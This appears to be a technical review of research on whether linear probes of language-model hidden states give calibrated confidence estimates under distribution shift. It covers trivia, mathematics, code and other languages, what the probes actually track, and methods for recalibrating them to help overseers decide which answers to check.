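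Srey and colleagues also applied probes trained on all seven question sets to open-ended passages about people, cities, films and other subjects. They split each passage into single factual claims and scored each one. On average, the better probes were competitive with methods that generate five samples per question, though in some subjects they were close to chance. These results are more encouraging than the long-answer results in ProbeDrift, perhaps because a 37-word answer, unlike a single claim, can be partly right and partly wrong. Stacey and colleagues also tried a probe that Obeso and colleagues had built to flag invented details in long texts, using 10,000 training examples. When the probe was used to score whole answers instead, its PRR on the long ones was −0.02.

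### Calibration across factual question sets

A probe that ranks answers well on new data may still give the wrong probabilities. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They fitted a linear probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. They chose the layer and other settings on TriviaQA alone, then applied the unchanged probe to other question collections, with 1,000 questions and ten sampled answers to each.

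The results below are for Qwen3-14B. The recalibrated column shows stated confidence after Xi and colleagues corrected its scale using TriviaQA answers, the same data used to train the probe. The reference for the skill score is the model's accuracy on that set.

| Question set | Model's accuracy | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Recalibrated stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Probe skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
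| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.015 | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.948 | 0.59 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.27 | 0.014 | 0.529 | 0.267 | 0.913 | 0.50 |
| Natural Questions | 0.44 | 0.078 | 0.436 | 0.245 | 0.826 | 0.28 |
| SimpleQA | 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.704 | −0.23 |

On TriviaQA, recalibrated stated confidence was as well calibrated as the probe, but on the other datasets its calibration error was three to nineteen times the probe's. This is the best evidence so far that hidden states can yield probabilities that stay better calibrated on unfamiliar data than the model's stated confidence. The probe's advantage did not come from visible signs in the reasoning. A classifier that used only features of the text had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA but between 0.251 and 0.405 on the other datasets.

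EntityQuestions is the most impressive case because the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 27%. Under label shift, where only the base rate of correct answers changes, an answer given 0.5 confidence would have been right just 12% of the time. But the probe stayed calibrated, with its confidence falling along with accuracy. The hidden states must therefore have differed in a way that indicated the model was less likely to get these questions right, which fits covariate shift better than label shift.

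Grading errors are unlikely to explain the result. Xi and colleagues took 500 of the TriviaQA answers and manually reviewed all 214 that did not exactly match the answer key. They corrected two labels, which left the probe's ECE unchanged.

However, the low ECE on EntityQuestions is partly due to the choice of probe. For each model, 40 combinations of layer and settings did about equally well on TriviaQA, so a developer with only TriviaQA answers could have chosen any of them. The worst of those for Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on Natural Questions and 0.132 on SimpleQA. Even these figures are far below those for recalibrated stated confidence.

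The amount of training data and the fitting method probably mattered too. Srey and colleagues' probes on averaged hidden states had an average ECE of 0.23 even on familiar questions. The researchers trained each probe on about 800 answers and stopped when the ranking was best. Xi and colleagues had more than ten times as many answers and also considered calibration when selecting a probe.

The SimpleQA results show that ECE can be low even when confidence estimates are poor. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, which is larger than the model's accuracy of 6.6%. Stating 6.6% confidence for every answer would have given a better Brier score. Murphy's decomposition shows that the probe was also poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Its resolution was 0.004 out of a possible 0.061, compared with 0.116 out of 0.197 on TriviaQA.

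Results were similar for Ministral-3-8B, the other model in the study, with an ECE of 0.023 on TriviaQA, 0.043 on EntityQuestions and 0.106 on Natural Questions.

### From trivia to mathematics

Xi and colleagues also applied the TriviaQA probe for Qwen3-14B to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They scored only the 70% of solutions in which the model gave its confidence in a readable form, and 94.4% of these were right. The probe still distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398 and its Brier score was 0.236. Always stating 94.4% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.053, so the probe's skill relative to that baseline was about −3.5.

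These figures narrow down what went wrong. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was at least $0.944-0.398=0.546$. It could be higher only if the probe was overconfident in some bins, which would offset its underconfidence in others. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the total overstatement is at most the share of wrong answers, 0.056. That leaves at least 0.342 of understatement, and average confidence was therefore at most

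$$0.944-0.342+0.056=0.658.$$

The rise in the base rate from 73% on TriviaQA to 94% in mathematics does not by itself explain the probe's average confidence. On TriviaQA, that average was close to 0.73, and right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones, so a higher share of right answers alone would have raised the average above 0.73. The actual average in mathematics was between 0.55 and 0.66. The probe must therefore have given less confidence to the hidden states for right answers in mathematics than to those for right answers in trivia.

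The base-rate correction would therefore be the wrong fix, although it would help. Even under the most favourable assumptions, it would raise the average only to about 0.92, which is still below the accuracy.

Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045 on the same solutions because the model usually states high confidence and was usually right here. But its Brier score was 0.052, almost exactly the score from always stating 94.4%, and its AUROC was 0.638. An overseer with time to check a few solutions would still do better to follow the probe's ranking, but one who took the probe's confidence literally would check far too many.

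### Other news sources and harder competitions

Sarfati and colleagues tested their forecasting probes on a milder change in data. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, predicts the outcome of news events in a few words, and a probe estimates how likely each prediction is to come true. On questions like those in its training data, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. On questions from Sky Sports the figures were 0.064 and 0.089, and on questions from Al Jazeera they were 0.140 and 0.178.

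The probe kept its advantage, but its error more than tripled on Al Jazeera. The sports questions also differed from most of the training questions in that their prompts lacked retrieved news articles. The probe apparently still worked fairly well without them.

On familiar forecasts, the probe ranked answers no better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so its advantage was entirely in calibration. Sarfati and colleagues compared the probe with the model's raw stated confidence. Recalibrating that confidence on past forecasts might have closed the gap, though results from Xi and colleagues suggest that the correction might not have lasted on other news sources. Stated confidence also ranked answers less well on Al Jazeera, with an AUROC of 0.587, and recalibration can't fix that.

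Sarfati and colleagues did include recalibrated baselines in their mathematics experiments. They trained probes on about 4,000 problems from a standard collection and tested them on 145 harder problems from the American competitions AIME and AMC, with four answers per problem. They used two versions of Qwen3-8B, one of which had extra training to state calibrated confidence. The table compares the probe with the best other method on each measure.

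| Model | Probe AUROC | Best other AUROC | Probe ECE | Best other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Trained for calibration | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The probe was clearly better on both measures for the original model. For the model trained for calibration, the probe still ranked answers better, but recalibrated stated confidence had lower ECE. For either model, the probe is the better choice for an overseer deciding which answers to check first. An overseer who accepts answers above a fixed threshold has reason to consider the trained model's recalibrated stated confidence instead.

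### Other languages, human and programming

A company that serves customers in many languages may have answers marked for correctness in only one. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained linear probes on a model's answers to French questions and applied them to the same questions in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. With Qwen3-8B, a probe applied at the end of the answer had an AUROC of 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. The probes generally ranked answers less accurately in languages less closely related to French, while their calibration changed less predictably.

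Differences in the model's accuracy between languages can't fully explain the loss of calibration, though Kyriakou and colleagues suggest they are the main cause. Qwen3-8B was right 18% of the time in both French and Spanish, and the probe ranked answers equally well in both, yet the probe's ECE was 0.12 in French and 0.20 in Spanish. Checking only accuracy and ranking would have missed this problem. Another probe, which reads the end of the question, had an ECE of 0.14 in both languages but ranked answers less well.

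For code, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* distinguishes whether a program is correct from whether a model's verdict on the program is correct. Its most successful probe for verdicts uses only part of the hidden state. The researchers found that part by copying pieces of the hidden state from one program's review into another's and checking which piece changed the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of token-probability confidence on familiar code, and 0.09 higher when the probe was moved between Python, C++ and Java.

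The advantage did not hold consistently for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, or for a different collection of programming problems. One collection contains algorithmic puzzles and the other contains practical tasks that use software libraries, and no method predicted verdicts reliably across the two. Predictions of whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but largely because the methods detected which problems were difficult, so these predictions would be much less useful to an overseer with several candidate solutions to one problem.

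### Easy training questions

A probe trained on easy questions has few errors to learn from. When Stacey and colleagues had GPT-5 grade answers to their science questions as right or wrong, it marked 93% right. A training set of 1,800 such answers would contain about 126 errors, or only 18 if the model's accuracy rose to 99%. A probe could separate those 18 from the correct answers by any incidental feature they shared, such as question length.

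The probes that coped with harder questions were fitted on data with many more wrong answers. Over a quarter of the 10,000 TriviaQA answers were wrong, and Sarfati and colleagues drew their mathematics problems from every level of difficulty. Xi and colleagues also fitted a probe on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, where Qwen3-14B was right 84% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, the probe's ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089 and its skill fell from about 0.24 to 0.12, but its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.828. A developer should therefore fit the probe on data that includes questions the model often gets wrong, even if the overseer's questions are mostly easy.

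### Why the studies disagree

Stacey and colleagues found that probes quickly fail on unfamiliar data, while Xi and colleagues found that one held up well. Much of this conflict comes from how much the test data differed from the training data. Xi and colleagues used the same model, instructions and grader for all four of their factual sets, and the answers were always short. ProbeDrift changed the length of answers or the task itself, and used far fewer training answers. When Xi and colleagues changed the task to mathematics, calibration failed in their study too.

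The choice of measure can hide a failure or exaggerate it. In mathematics and in Spanish, the probes still ranked answers well but their calibration got worse, which PRR or AUROC alone would not show. ECE alone can hide a decline in ranking. It was about the same on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, although AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.704 and skill became negative.

Token-probability confidence was a strong baseline in ProbeDrift, but it did badly for Xi and colleagues, with AUROCs between 0.477 and 0.724 on the factual sets, probably because their models reasoned first. Such a model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities whether or not it is right. In ProbeDrift the models answered directly, and a doubtful answer could still have a low probability. Srey and colleagues also had models answer directly and got an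 AUROC of only about 0.57 from token probabilities, but many of their questions required a fixed format, such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter, which may have weakened the measure, as fixed formats do for tool calls. The baseline's strength on short, direct answers may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works for current models that reason at length.

The skill score also assumes that the base rate is known. The skill of −0.23 on SimpleQA compares the probe with always stating 6.6%, the model's actual accuracy on those questions. An overseer facing new questions wouldn't know that figure and might assume the 73% accuracy measured on TriviaQA. Always stating 73% on SimpleQA would give a Brier score of 0.50, against the probe's 0.076, so the probe would have helped greatly. On MATH-500, always stating 73% would score 0.099, less than half the probe's 0.236. There the overseer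 would have done better to ignore the probe's probabilities and use only its ranking.

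## Experiments on what a confidence probe measures

Probes fitted on trivia stayed calibrated on some new question sets but not on others. The outcome should depend on which pattern the probe learned in training, since it can learn any pattern that correlates with correct answers. It might be tracking at least four things, namely whether this particular answer is correct, whether the model usually gets this kind of question right, how consistently the model would answer if asked again, or surface features of the text, such as its length.

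Correctness, consistency and fluency are hard to tell apart on familiar questions, because a model that is good at a kind of question usually gives answers with all three. They diverge on unfamiliar questions and on confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model would give nearly every time.

| What the probe reads | Several answers to one question | New subjects | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
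| Whether this answer is right | Ranks them well | Keeps working | Low score |
| Whether the model can answer this kind of question | Scores them all about the same | Fails on kinds missing from the training data | Low score only where the model often fails |
| How consistently the model answers | At best favours the commonest answer | Works where consistent answers are usually right | High score |
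| Surface features of the text | Favours text that looks like past right answers | Fails when style or format changes | High score if the text looks normal |

### Ranking answers to the same question

Xi and colleagues, whose trivia probe stayed fairly well calibrated on other factual questions, also tested whether it could tell right from wrong answers to a single question. They had sampled ten answers per question, so they could compute AUROC using only pairs of answers to the same question, where recognising an easy topic doesn't help. For Qwen3-14B, this within-question AUROC was 0.650, while the AUROC over all answers ranged from 0.704 to 0.948 on the four question sets. The probe ranked answers to the same question no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the samples.

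A probe can do well overall and still fail this test. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each question in the easy half of a dataset and 10% of the time on each question in the hard half. A probe that gives 0.9 to every answer in the easy half and 0.1 to every answer in the hard half is perfectly calibrated and has an overall AUROC of 0.90, but its within-question AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

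That probe would be very useful to an overseer deciding which answers to check among a thousand, each to a different question, but useless for picking the best of ten answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues used it to pick the highest-scoring sample, the chosen answer was correct about as often as a majority vote, and far less often than a perfect selector's choice would have been.

Software that regenerates an answer until the score is high enough can also produce false confidence. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time and the probe's score varies randomly between 0.7 and 0.97 from one sample to the next, some sample will eventually pass a threshold of 0.95, but its chance of being right will still be 80%.

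Kale's experiments on familiar questions support the same conclusion. On factual questions, the probes did only a little better after the model had answered than before, so most of the information they used was already available from the question.

### Accuracy and consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option. They trained a linear probe on the last layer and a small set of weights added inside the model. On topics left out of training, the resulting confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before training.

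They then compared this confidence with the consistency of the model's answers. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, they defined consistency as

$$1+\frac{\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln M}.$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it always picks the same one. A model that puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

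For Qwen3.5-9B, trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Many questions that the model reliably got wrong received high confidence. Confidence also never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was often lower. These results fit an estimator that detects how settled the model is on an answer but not whether the answer is correct.

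Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency there too. Across all the sets, confidence was closer to accuracy on test questions that resembled some training questions, and closer to consistency on the rest.

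This may not apply to an ordinary probe, which leaves the model unchanged. With the added weights, these models could learn how well they do on particular topics, which a frozen model can't. However, consistency tracking appeared early in training and persisted when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared. Because consistency tracking needs less training, it seems more likely to carry over to a frozen model. A probe on a frozen model might follow consistency even more closely than these models did, but a direct test would need the same comparison without the added weights.

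If a probe mostly tracks consistency, it should rank answers reasonably well on many new subjects, since a model that doesn't know something tends to give inconsistent answers. Its confidence values would be less reliable, because the accuracy of consistent answers varies by subject. Such a probe would also miss errors that the model repeats consistently, which may be common. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, or about a third of the total. Seventeen errors are too few for a good estimate, but an overseer with a 5% error limit can't ignore a share that large.

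### Errors that resemble knowledge

The sceptical view is that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by dividing factual errors into two kinds. In the first, a model has no information about an obscure person and may complete "was born in the city of" with any plausible city. In the second, a model wrongly completes the same phrase for Barack Obama with "Chicago", drawing on a real association, since Obama lived and worked there for years.

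To separate these cases, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They labeled an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 correct answers.

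| AUROC against correct answers | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the last token, Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Token probability, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Associated errors are a minority overall, but they cluster on well-known subjects, which people also ask about most. For the most popular third or so of subjects, LLaMA's answers were 52% correct, 14% associated errors and 34% unassociated errors. Even if a probe caught every unassociated error and nothing else, 21% of the answers left for an overseer would be wrong.

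I'd expect a defender of probes to point at the 0.69.

A score of 0.69 is well above chance, and token probability's score is not, so the hidden states hold some information about associated errors that the output lacks. A better probe might find more, since this one read the last layer, which did worse than the middle layers in most of the other experiments. But this probe was trained on 1,000 associated errors and tested on others of the same kind. A developer who trains on whatever errors turn up will have a mixture of kinds, and has no particular reason to expect a score as high as 0.69.

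Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a more optimistic account, in which models' hidden states contain information about accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. They put each question 50 times to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear probe to predict the share of right answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with that share. They fitted another probe to predict the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 would be exactly perpendicular). Stated confidence therefore seems to depend on a different part of the hidden state from the one that predicts accuracy.

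Adding a "confidence direction" to Mistral-7B's hidden states moved its average stated confidence on mathematics from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%, depending on the amount added and its sign. When the accuracy probe set the amount for each question, Mistral's calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.351 to 0.033.

This is good evidence that stated confidence leaves out information in the model's hidden states, but it only partly answers the sceptics. The probe was trained to predict the model's success rate on each question, so the result concerns which questions a model can answer. Miao and Ungar don't report how the probe did on questions the model consistently got wrong because of a misleading association. Both accounts can be true if hidden states reveal most gaps in a model's knowledge but few of its false beliefs.

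### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for the two signals inside the hidden state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero:

$$z=f\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

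Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$, called a feature, is more likely than an entry of $x$ to correspond to one recognisable thing. For Llama-3.1-8B, $x$ has 4,096 entries and $z$ has 32,768.

The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and measured the entropy of its probabilities over the four options. They called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and dropped the middle half. They classed 700 features as uncertainty features because these were more active for uncertain right answers than for confident right ones. Another 255 were classed as error features because they were more active for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones. A further 102 met both conditions.

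To find out what the features do, the researchers set a feature to zero, decoded the result, added only the resulting change to the model's hidden state, and let the model continue. This method preserves the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to capture. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. Removing an error feature usually left accuracy unchanged, with an average change of −0.03 points.

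Removing 55 of the mixed features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, while removing random features raised it only to 62.0%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the mixed features harm the model's output. But removing the mixed features also cut the average entropy by 75%, to 0.205. With four options, entropy that low means the model gave its chosen option an average probability of at least 85%, yet it was right 63% of the time. An overseer would probably prefer the original model, which was wrong about as often but much less confident.

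The error features were also poor predictors. A classifier using them stayed near chance, while one using just three mixed features from a middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the output alone reached 0.805. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) likewise found that adding hidden states to a strong combination of output measures raised its AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.039.

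The finding that error features form a separate group is the least secure. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead of dropping the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's error features remained error features, and most of the others became mixed. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. The safer conclusion is that the features that best predicted errors also reflected uncertainty, so a probe built on them would have trouble detecting confident errors.

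### Kinds of reasoning failure

Long solutions can go wrong in several ways that a right-or-wrong label doesn't distinguish. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two sizes of Qwen3. They cut each solution off at many points and had the model finish it from each one, usually eight or sixteen times. If continuations almost never succeeded, even from the start, the problem was too hard for the model. If they still sometimes succeeded from the end of the reasoning, the solution was a near miss. In the remaining cases, continuations sometimes succeeded up to a particular step, but almost never after it.

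A probe trained on final correctness was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Yet it gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to more than two thirds of all wrong solutions. The share was 80% for solutions to problems too hard for the model, 81% for solutions ruined by a single step, and 47% for near misses, which were the rarest kind. The ECE could still be low because most solutions were right.

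An overseer who accepts only scores above 0.95 would catch more of these errors, but the ranking would still be a problem, because the probe gave its lowest scores to solutions that another attempt might well have fixed and its highest to mistakes the model had settled on. A probe that measured consistency would produce roughly this ranking, although the experiment didn't measure consistency directly.

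A differently trained probe reversed the order using the same hidden states. Its labels for wrong solutions were the success rates of the continuations, not the final result. The original probe had a 0.76 chance of scoring a solution ruined by one step above a near miss, while this one had a 0.40 chance. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole change, but a developer evidently has some choice about what a probe measures.

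Surface features explained much of the original probe's success. A classifier that saw only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the probe. After Subhnil and colleagues removed the influence of five simple variables, including length and problem difficulty, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.72, so it still captured some information beyond these variables, but less than its original score suggested. They also trained probes on the smaller model to find the step where a solution went wrong, and in ten runs, none of these probes beat a rule that used only the solution's length.

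Artificial test statements cause a similar problem. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results but noted that many of the false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. A probe could do well on these by detecting implausible text. A model's own errors are usually plausible, and Servedio and colleagues found that it was still difficult for probes to generalise to text the model had written.

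### Decoding information and using it

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain decodable information about errors, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could answer or decline. They subtracted the average hidden state on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted this difference while the model handled new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the time when pushed furthest toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed furthest toward high confidence. However, they chose the two groups of questions partly by how likely the model was to decline,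 so some of this effect may come from changing the tendency to decline directly rather than through confidence.

The same experiments suggest that the confidence that guides a model's behaviour isn't the best predictor of its errors. Stated confidence helped predict when models would decline to answer, even after accounting for their output probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

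Attempts to use a probe's signal to correct errors have had poor results. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, about 0.20 higher than detection from the text, but all four interventions failed to fix the errors it detected. Copying hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones reduced accuracy to zero. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a signal that could help decide whether to withhold an answer the model had already written, but steering along that signal didn't correct the answer. A developer also can't tell from a probe's weights which features matter to the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that the features most aligned with a truth probe need not be the ones that drive behaviour.

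A probe can still help an overseer if the model doesn't use the signal it reads, just as a barometer helps to predict rain without causing it. But a signal that the model doesn't use may be easier to lose. An update could rearrange it without making the model's answers worse, and ordinary tests of the model would not reveal that the probe had stopped working.

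## Experiments on keeping a probe calibrated

Developers can sometimes repair a probe that no longer suits its setting, but how they do so depends on the data they have from that setting. If they have some answers marked right or wrong, they can correct the probe's scale. If the answers are unmarked, they can measure how unfamiliar each one is and rely more on another signal for the unfamiliar ones. If they have no answers from the setting, they have to prepare the probe before conditions change.

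### Rescaling with marked answers

Logistic recalibration needs few labeled answers because it fits only a slope and an intercept. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tested it after an unusually large change of subject, from code to ordinary language. They trained a probe on programs written by GPT-4o to predict which parts would need editing before each program passed its tests. GPT-4o's hidden states aren't public, so the probe used those of a much smaller open model that processed the same code. They then applied the probe to 1,200 ordinary-language answers from a dataset built to test whether software can detect invented claims.

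The probe was overconfident on these answers but still ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Rescaling its confidences on marked answers from the same collection improved its calibration, but its skill score was still only 0.07. A calibrated probe with that score gives confidences with a standard deviation of at most 13 percentage points, so most of them stay close to the base rate. An overseer who accepts only answers with confidence above 95% would accept few, unless nearly all the answers were right.

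Gros and Devanbu also left out one collection of programming problems at a time and fitted the probe on the other three. These results are for code written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The probe uses that model's hidden states to estimate whether each line can stay as it is.

| Collection left out | AUROC | Skill before rescaling | Skill after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
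| MBPP+ | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| RepoCod | 0.57 | −0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Rescaling brought the ECE close to zero every time, but it recovered skill only where the probe still ranked lines well. RepoCod is the closest to an overseer's work because it comes from real software projects, while the other collections contain self-contained exercises. On RepoCod, the probe ranked lines only slightly better than chance, and its ECE of 0.00 means little because rescaling gave nearly every line the same confidence.

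Agreement among samples worked better on RepoCod. The researchers had the model write each program five more times and counted how often each token of the original reappeared. After rescaling, this signal had a skill of 0.13 for Qwen's code and 0.19 for GPT-4o's, compared with 0.08 for the better of two probes.

The number of marked answers a developer needs depends on whether they are rescaling the probe's output or refitting the whole probe. The rescaling tests used about 130 to 520 marked programs per collection, which is plenty because rescaling fits only two numbers. Refitting the whole probe need not take many more. Zollo and colleagues fitted both a probe and its scale on 400 marked questions from each question set, and the average ECE was 0.051 across 36 combinations of model and question set.

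An overseer needs further labels to show that the repaired probe is safe to act on. Even if every checked answer above the threshold is right, the overseer must check 59 to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such answers are wrong. If one is wrong, the overseer must check 93.

### Falling back on another signal

Stacey and colleagues propose hybrid back-off, a method that needs no marked answers from the new setting. It combines a probe with token-probability confidence and gives the probe less weight when an answer's hidden state is unfamiliar.

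The method first measures how far the hidden state lies from those of the training answers. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, in which a deviation counts for more if the training answers vary little in that direction. Next, it ranks this distance among the distances of the $N$ training answers. An answer with rank $r$ gets an unfamiliarity of $R=r/(N+1)$, which is near 0 for the most typical answers and near 1 for the most unusual. The weight on token probability is then

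$$w=\min(R+0.5,\;1),$$

and the probe gets the remaining $1-w$. Finally, the method replaces each of the two scores with its rank in the test set, which puts them on the same scale, and takes the weighted average.

Suppose an answer is more unusual than a quarter of the training answers, so $R$ is 0.25 and token probability gets a weight of 0.75. If the probe ranks the answer above 80% of the test set and token probability ranks it above 40%, the combined score is $0.25\times80+0.75\times40=50$.

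The probe never gets more than half the weight, and it gets none for any answer more unusual than the median training answer. On familiar data, where $R$ is spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, the probe's average weight is about one eighth.

The scores below are prediction-rejection ratios, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Answers and model | Shift | Probe | Token probability | Hybrid |
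|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| | Mildest | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Three larger shifts | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short, Gemma-2-9B | None | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | Mildest | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| | Three larger shifts | 0.11 to 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long, Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Long, Gemma-2-9B | None | 0.32 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

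On short answers, the hybrid beat both of its components on familiar data and, for Llama, under the mildest shift as well. Under larger shifts it matched token probability exactly, evidently because almost every answer was too unfamiliar for the hybrid to use the probe. Falling back on token probability works well when token probability is reliable. On long answers, however, token probability ranked no better than chance, and the fallback lost much of the probe's signal even on familiar data. Stacey and colleagues designed the method for short answers and left long ones to future work.

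The ranking step also limits the method's use, because it requires the whole test set at once and an overseer often receives answers one at a time. Ranking each answer against a stored batch of earlier ones might work, but that would differ from the method they tested. The method also outputs ranks rather than probabilities. If an update made half of the model's answers wrong, the highest-ranked answers would still score close to 100, so an overseer with a fixed threshold would need answers marked right or wrong to convert the ranks to probabilities.

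The agreement-based method of Zollo and colleagues produces a probability without marked answers. The model answers each of 400 unmarked questions at least twice. Half of the questions train a probe to predict whether another answer will agree with the first, and the other half calibrate its output. Once trained and calibrated, the probe needs only one answer per question. With two answers per unmarked question, the average ECE was 0.083, compared with 0.197 for raw token probabilities and 0.051 with 400 marked questions.

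Marked answers lowered the ECE only slightly in mathematics, from 0.046 to 0.038, but on factual questions they lowered it from 0.119 to 0.064. This is probably because models repeat false facts more consistently than miscalculations, so agreement is a poorer substitute for correctness on factual questions.

### Preparing a probe with easy questions

A developer may have only easy training questions and no data from the new setting. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* simulates this case with about 1,000 science and common-sense questions that the tested models got right more than 90% of the time. The researchers impaired the model so that it made more mistakes, fitted a linear probe on the impaired model's hidden states, and used the probe on the original model.

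They tried two ways of impairing a model. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the model's attention layers to zero. Unlearning trains the model in reverse on selected questions, which makes its usual answers less likely. They chose the amount of impairment without using any hard questions, by picking the setting that gave the probe's confidences the widest spread on easy ones.

The tests used two sets of hard science questions, three models, and probes placed either before or after the answer, giving 12 combinations. Compared with ordinary probes fitted on the same easy questions, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of the 12 combinations and unlearning improved it in 10. But dropout lowered the AUROC in 6, so most of its benefit came from reducing overconfidence rather than from better ranking.

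By the Brier score, the repaired probes were still weak. The dropout probes scored better than a constant confidence equal to the model's actual accuracy in only 2 of the 12 combinations. However, an overseer facing unfamiliar questions wouldn't know that accuracy. On one hard set, Llama-3.1-8B was right only 25% of the time. Always stating 90%, roughly its accuracy on the easy questions, would have scored 0.61 there, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary probe after the answer and 0.23 for the dropout probe. An overseer would be much safer with the dropout probe, though it was not very accurate at separating right answers from wrong ones.

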